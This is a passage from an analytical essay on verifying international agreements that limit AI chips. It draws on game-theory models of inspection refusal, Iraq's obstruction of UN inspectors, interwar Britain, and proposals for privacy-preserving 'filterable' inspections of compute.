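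Officials whose records are poor would then have to worry about both overcounting and undercounting their chips. The agreement could let them list doubtful chips separately, with no payment and no fine, until inspectors had worked out what happened to those chips. The list would need a limit, perhaps 1 per cent of the register, or a state could use it to delay questions about chips it had hidden.

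A state that gave up the right to charge for visits would want something in return when it signed, so the payer would still have to give something for free access. But the parties would fix that amount before any building looked suspicious, so the state could not increase it by putting up a fence and a power line to make a site look suspicious. The March 1999 agreement did this on a small scale. American negotiators asked for repeat visits because they expected the first one to find nothing conclusive, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Daily Press Briefing* (1999), so they did not have to bargain for the second visit from scratch.

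Paying after the count works well when the payer is buying chips, but it can't fix a payment for access. Suppose Washington had held back the food until its inspectors had seen the tunnels. It would have rewarded a false alarm if it paid only for an empty site, and a violation if it paid only for a reactor. A flat fee for letting the inspectors in would have left the profit from suspicion unchanged. Of the four rules, only access without payment would have removed that profit.

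## Why might a state with nothing to hide refuse inspectors?

A state may refuse inspectors because they would find less than others believe it has. If it owns 60,000 chips and has let a payer believe it owns 100,000, an inspection would cost it money even though it has hidden nothing. Outsiders cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the state is exaggerating its programme or hiding a data centre. Some states that are doing neither also refuse, because inspectors can also be spies. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s, when it no longer had banned weapons, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it still had them.

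### How much a refusal tells the payer

Suppose a payer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state is hiding chips, a 30 per cent chance that it is bluffing about chips it doesn't have, and a 40 per cent chance that it is doing neither. The payer expects the state to refuse inspection 90 per cent of the time if it is hiding chips, 80 per cent if it is bluffing and 20 per cent if it is doing neither.

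Out of 1,000 such states, 590 would refuse, of which 270 are hiding something, 240 are bluffing and 80 are honest. After a refusal, the chance that the state is hiding something is therefore about 46 per cent, the chance that it is bluffing is about 41 per cent, and the chance that it is honest has fallen to about 14 per cent.

The payer has learned that the state is probably not honest, but very little about whether it is hiding chips or bluffing. The two were equally likely before the refusal, and the odds are now nine to eight in favour of hiding. The payer should search harder if the state is hiding chips, but stop offering money if it is bluffing. If the payer forgot that states bluff, it would compare only the 270 hiding states with the 80 honest ones and be 77 per cent sure of concealment.

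These rates are invented. A bluffer would not always have reason to refuse inspectors. A state that exaggerates only its plans can let them in, because inspectors can't disprove a plan. The 80 per cent applies to a state that claims chips it should already have, or hints at a secret programme that doesn't exist.

### A small power that keeps the world guessing

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) contains the best-known model of this behaviour. A big power faces a small power that may be trying to acquire advanced weapons. Each knows its own type but not the other's. The small power is usually "normal", but with a small probability it is "crazy", meaning that it values the weapons more and might share them with terrorists. The big power can be a dove, a hawk or an opportunist. A dove gains nothing by attacking an unarmed opponent. A hawk would attack whether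 or not the small power was armed. An opportunist would attack an unarmed small power but not an armed one that was probably normal.

The game has five steps:

1. Each side learns its own type.
2. The big power sends a message, which commits it to nothing.
3. The small power decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, and learns privately whether it worked.
4. The small power admits or refuses inspectors, who never make mistakes.
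5. The big power attacks or leaves it alone.

Baliga and Sjöström describe three equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. If inspections cost almost nothing, every other equilibrium has practically the same results as one of these three.

| Equilibrium | What the small power does | What the big power does |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Always tries to arm, and admits inspectors if it succeeds | Opportunists attack only if it is unarmed |
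| Full ambiguity | Always refuses inspectors; a normal type may not try to arm | Attacks if it would gain enough, without knowing whether the small power is armed |
| Mixed inspections | Follows full disclosure after a tough message and full ambiguity after a conciliatory one | Some opportunists send the tough message; all other types send the conciliatory one |

The ambiguous equilibrium is surprising because refusing to disclose something often reveals it. A restaurant with a top hygiene score displays it, the next best does the same, and soon customers assume the worst of any restaurant that displays nothing. Economists call this unravelling. By the same reasoning, an armed small power should show its weapons to deter an attack, so any state that refused inspectors would reveal that it was unarmed.

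A state with nothing to hide may still refuse inspectors, because inspectors can see weapons but not intentions. If small powers normally keep quiet, the big power may suspect that a state showing off its weapons is the crazy type, and attack to keep the weapons from terrorists. The suspicion is reasonable, since the crazy type gains more from keeping its weapons and avoiding war. Normal states with weapons therefore refuse inspectors too, and unarmed states are safer because they also refuse.

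Inspections remove this protection. Once they show that the small power is unarmed, an opportunist will attack, and the opportunist cannot credibly promise not to. A small power that expects inspection therefore always tries to arm first. A tough message amounts to a demand for inspections, so it makes arming more likely.

Invented figures can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose the big power's gain from attacking is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. It loses an extra 2 if it attacks an armed opponent. It loses 0.5 if it leaves a normal small power armed, and 6 if it leaves a crazy one armed. One small power in ten is crazy. A weapons programme works 80 per cent of the time, and running one lowers the small power's payoff by 35 per cent of the weapons' expected value in a war. An unarmed small power that is attacked loses 1.2 times what the weapons would be worth to it in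 the fighting.

In this example, under full disclosure, the small power ends up armed 80 per cent of the time, and the big power attacks 12 per cent of the time. Under full ambiguity, a normal small power tries to arm only 57 per cent of the time. The chance that the small power is armed falls to 49 per cent, but the chance of an attack rises to 35 per cent. Every type of big power prefers ambiguity, while the small power would be slightly better off if everyone disclosed. It still refuses inspectors, because opening up alone would make it look crazy.

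The result depends on the cost of arming. If weapons are so expensive that a normal small power wouldn't build them even under inspection, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity. If they are very cheap, the small power builds them either way.

### When the prize is money

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the small power wants to avoid an attack, and nobody offers to pay it. *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen, 2012) adds a stronger state that can offer money for verified disarmament, as well as attack or do nothing. The paper compares a game in which the stronger state can see whether the other state has armed with one in which it can't. A "motivated" state values the weapon for its own sake, whereas a normal state wants it only if it expects an attack.

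Suppose the weapon is worth $3 billion to a motivated state, and either kind of state could build it for $1 billion. The payer thinks the two kinds are equally likely. A motivated state that kept the weapon would do the payer $20 billion of harm, and attacking an armed state would cost the payer $30 billion.

With inspections, the payer offers $3 billion to a state that has built the weapon and nothing to one that hasn't. Both the normal state and the motivated state therefore build it, hand it over and make a profit of $2 billion. Without inspections, the payer offers the $3 billion two thirds of the time. The normal state builds nothing and collects an average of $2 billion by bluffing, while the motivated state builds the weapon 30 per cent of the time.

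A normal state therefore earns as much from bluffing as from building a weapon to sell. Benson and Wen conclude more generally that refusing inspection never makes payment more likely. They add that civilian nuclear aid under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is in practice a payment for accepting inspectors. In 2010 the International Atomic Energy Agency spent $114 million on 890 aid projects. The average of about $128,000 per project is probably too little to persuade a state to give up a serious weapons programme.

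Inspection does not fully remedy exaggeration in this model, because the normal state responds by building a real weapon to sell. The refrigerant factories did much the same when they made extra gas to destroy.

The model also assumes that any state can build the weapon, so it may understate how useful bluffing is. A state that can't build one, or would have to spend more than the payer offers, can profit only if nobody checks. If the payer offered $25,000 a chip, for example, a state would lose money by buying chips at $30,000 to surrender but could profit by claiming chips it didn't have, so it would have good reason to keep inspectors out.

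A potential attacker has to decide while it is still in doubt, and the doubt alone may deter it. But a payer can refuse to pay until it has seen the chips. In that case, refusing inspectors protects the bluff without earning the state anything, unless the payer is so worried that it pays anyway.

### Three explanations for Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to give up its weapons of mass destruction under UN inspection, and economic sanctions were to stay until it did. It concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. Investigators who searched the country after the American invasion of 2003 concluded that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Researchers disagree about why Iraq kept obstructing inspectors when it had so little left to hide.

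One answer is that Saddam was bluffing. An Iraqi general called the strategy "deterrence by doubt". According to a post-war study cited by Baliga and Sjöström, Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought this would encourage his enemies to attack. Benson and Wen report that Saddam and his deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, both confirmed they had wanted to deter Iran and a Shiite uprising. David Kay, who led the American search for the weapons, also thought Saddam had wanted the benefits of having them without the drawbacks.

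Most of this evidence is testimony given afterwards. Saddam and Aziz were prisoners by then, and a defeated leader might prefer to be remembered for a clever bluff. The theory also assumes that Saddam cared more about frightening Iran than about reassuring the United States, which was already bombing his country occasionally. Benson and Wen call Iraq an impure example because it belonged to the non-proliferation treaty and did let inspectors in, though it made their work difficult.

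Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, puts more weight on Iraq's earlier lies. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) argues that the leadership could not find a way to get the sanctions lifted. Revealing more about its old programmes made lifting them unlikely, because each admission confirmed that its earlier declarations had been false, but continuing to deny everything also left the sanctions in place. The leadership also had trouble controlling the officials who were supposed to carry out its policy. Braut-Hegghammer uses new primary sources from inside the Iraqi state to trace disagreements among officials over what to disclose and what to deny.

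A third explanation is that Saddam was protecting himself. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that the United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him while it demanded inspections. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The Special Security Office, which had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes, also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his security.

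Coe and Vaynman rely partly on captured recordings of meetings in which Saddam and senior officials discussed whether giving in to inspectors would endanger the regime. They also note that almost all the blocked visits were to sites connected with Saddam's security, such as his palaces. That pattern is weak evidence on its own, because a regime that still had weapons might have kept them in the same places. The recordings are better evidence, since Saddam had no obvious reason to speak for the historical record in a private meeting.

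Protecting the regime is therefore the most convincing explanation for the blocked visits, though this doesn't rule out the others. Saddam could have feared a coup and also enjoyed Iran's uncertainty. Coe and Vaynman go further and reject deterrence by doubt, citing research that found no evidence for it and plenty against it. The cheater's dilemma instead explains why Iraq's declarations remained hard to believe even when they were closer to the truth.

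Senior American officials read Saddam's refusals as a sign of hidden weapons, though some intelligence analysts suggested that he was worried about his own safety. By 2002 the intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of active weapons programmes. They expected little, because Iraq had been so good at concealment before, so the lack of evidence could hardly count in Iraq's favour.

A state in a restraint bargain could also end up refusing inspectors when it has nothing left to hide. Suppose it hides 20,000 chips when it signs, regrets this two years later and wants to declare them. Declaring them would prove to the payer that the original register was false, and the payer might stop its payments. If the state quietly scrapped the chips instead and sales records later revealed the purchase, it would have no way to account for them. It might then keep inspectors away from its old sites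 even though no hidden chips remained. An agreement could make honesty easier by allowing late corrections for a reduced fine.

### Enough access to convince, but not enough to endanger

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as one of several cases to explain why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. In their theory, inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side is tempted to use the information in a war or arms race.

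In their model, one state can secretly try to build new arms, while the other offers it better terms for not doing so. In each period, an attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Monitoring detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability *τ*. *S* is the most that the other state can offer as a reward for compliance, and *G* is what the new arms would gain the cheater compared with being caught. If we ignore the lower value of future payoffs, the state will comply when

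[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The right-hand side is the expected gain from trying to cheat. The left-hand side is the expected loss of the reward, which ends if monitoring catches the attempt or the new arms appear.

Suppose *S* is 10, *k* is 1, *λ* is 10 per cent and *G* is 60. Cheating then has an expected gain of 5, so monitoring has to detect at least 44 per cent of unsuccessful attempts. If *G* is 100, it has to detect at least 89 per cent. Suppose also that any inspection good enough to detect more than 60 per cent would reveal so much that the inspecting side would prefer to attack. A deal is then possible when *G* is 60, with detection between 44 and 60 per cent, but not when *G* is 100.

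Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Fear of cheating alone therefore can't explain a refusal, because the suspected state could always offer more access. In this model and in Baliga and Sjöström's, access is dangerous because the inspecting side can't credibly promise not to exploit what it learns. A payer that wants a bluffer to admit inspectors has a similar problem, because it is unlikely to promise to keep paying for a programme that turns out to be small.

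Between the world wars, British ministers resisted arms inspections to hide their country's military weakness. France wanted inspections as part of any deal to limit armies and air forces. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how little help it could give.

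The British archives leave little doubt about the motive, so this is a clearer case than Iraq of a state refusing inspection to protect a bluff. But Britain was protecting an alliance, and nobody was paying it for weapons it didn't have. The same governments did agree to limit large warships, because spies and reporters could see a battleship under construction, so no inspector had to enter a dockyard.

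Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance without exposing other secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors to have the same access to its own factories. In the second round of talks, it designed a sensor to check missiles as they left a factory, which would show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. This helped make possible the 1987 treaty that eliminated both countries' intermediate-range land-based missiles.

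### Would AI inspections give away too much?

Jane Vaynman, who developed the theory with Andrew Coe, has since applied it to AI with Tristan Volpe. Their earlier study, *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies and found that arms control is hardest when a weapon both looks like its civilian counterpart and is deeply integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors then need more access, which exposes more secrets. States had failed to reach agreements on almost every technology in this "dead zone", including drones and cyber weapons.

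In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone" of arms control, where inspections thorough enough to detect cheating would also expose too many other secrets. They argue that nuclear inspectors could visit a power station without learning much about a country's military forces, but inspectors verifying limits on a large AI model would probably need its algorithms, its training data and details of how the state used it. They therefore expect an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency to fail.

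Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for example by requiring it to carry a digital watermark or run on separate hardware. This would help inspectors tell military from civilian systems, but it would not help a payer count a state's chips. The cartel may also fail because, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, states would have too much reason to cheat if a secret lead could last long or bring a large advantage.

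If they are right about the dead zone, a refusal is even weaker evidence about AI than in the example above. Suppose fear of spying makes honest states refuse 60 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent. After a refusal, the chances are 36 per cent that the state is hiding something, 32 per cent that it is bluffing and 32 per cent that it is honest, so the payer has learned almost nothing about which it is.

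Their argument is strongest for rules about what a model can do or what a data centre computes. Counting chips requires much less access. Even so, a count reveals how much computing capacity a state could use in a crisis, and a search for hidden chips may lead inspectors into military bases.

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, is more hopeful but expects the problem to reinforce itself. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs without capping them. Each side restricts the data it provides because it fears what the other could infer from the monitoring. Domestic opponents use the resulting doubt about compliance to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis can improve both the monitoring and the spying. Even a simple series of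 reports that a data centre has complied may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments.

Daley compares this with the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was prepared to accept, rather than a technical measurement. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspection.

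Daley's main remedy is "filterability", a system's ability to show the other side whether a state has kept to the agreement while revealing as little else as possible. The inspected state could check what the system had collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would test how much it leaked when someone queried it repeatedly or combined its answers with satellite images and other data.

Coe and Vaynman discuss an older version of the idea, in which a trusted third party inspects a state and reports only whether it has complied. But the other side may plant spies in the inspection team, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq. Daley wants technical safeguards so that the inspected state does not have to simply trust the inspectors. Nobody knows whether these safeguards would withstand a hostile government. Daley cites recent work that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but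 says that extending it to frontier computing is a conjecture.

### Would privacy also protect a bluff?

Daley doesn't discuss states that exaggerate, but a filter could easily keep their exaggeration hidden. Suppose an agreement caps a state at 120,000 chips, and the state owns 60,000 but has hinted that it owns 100,000. A filtered inspection would correctly show that the state was below the cap, without revealing that it had 40,000 fewer chips than it had hinted. The state could even use the result to support its claim, because it had admitted inspectors and they had found nothing wrong.

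If the agreement only limits chips, this drawback may be worth accepting. A bluffer that can keep its secret has less reason to refuse, as does an honest state that fears spies. Refusals would mainly come from states with hidden chips. Suppose the filter reduces the refusal rate to 20 per cent for bluffers and 5 per cent for honest states, but leaves it at 90 per cent for states hiding chips. The chance that a refusing state is hiding chips would then rise from 46 to 77 per cent.

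A payer that pays for each chip also needs to know that the state has at least as many chips as it wants to be paid for. A filter designed only to check the cap would conceal this. If the same inspection also checked for it, bluffers would again have a reason to refuse, and their refusals would again look like concealment.

The payer could instead ask for two separate checks. One would search for undeclared chips and report only whether the state had broken the limit. The other would count the chips that the state had offered to give up. A state that is hiding chips can usually accept the count, because it chooses which chips to offer. A state that is bluffing can accept the search, because it has nothing hidden. With the same starting chances as before, and assuming that the count is refused by 20 per cent of hiding states, 80 per cent of bluffers and 5 per cent of honest states, the results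 would look like this:

| What the state refuses | Hiding chips | Bluffing | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary inspection | 46% | 41% | 14% |
| An ordinary inspection, when honest states fear spies more | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| A filtered search for undeclared chips | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| A count of the chips it wants to sell | 19% | 75% | 6% |

The percentages depend on invented refusal rates, but separating the checks should still help if the real rates are different. If the state refuses the count, the payer can keep its money without working out why.

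A state that hides some chips and invents others would have reason to refuse both the payer's count and the inspection. A state that exaggerates only its plans could pass both. But the results of the payer's count could still reach a rival or an ally, so a government in Britain's position might turn down the money to keep its holdings secret.
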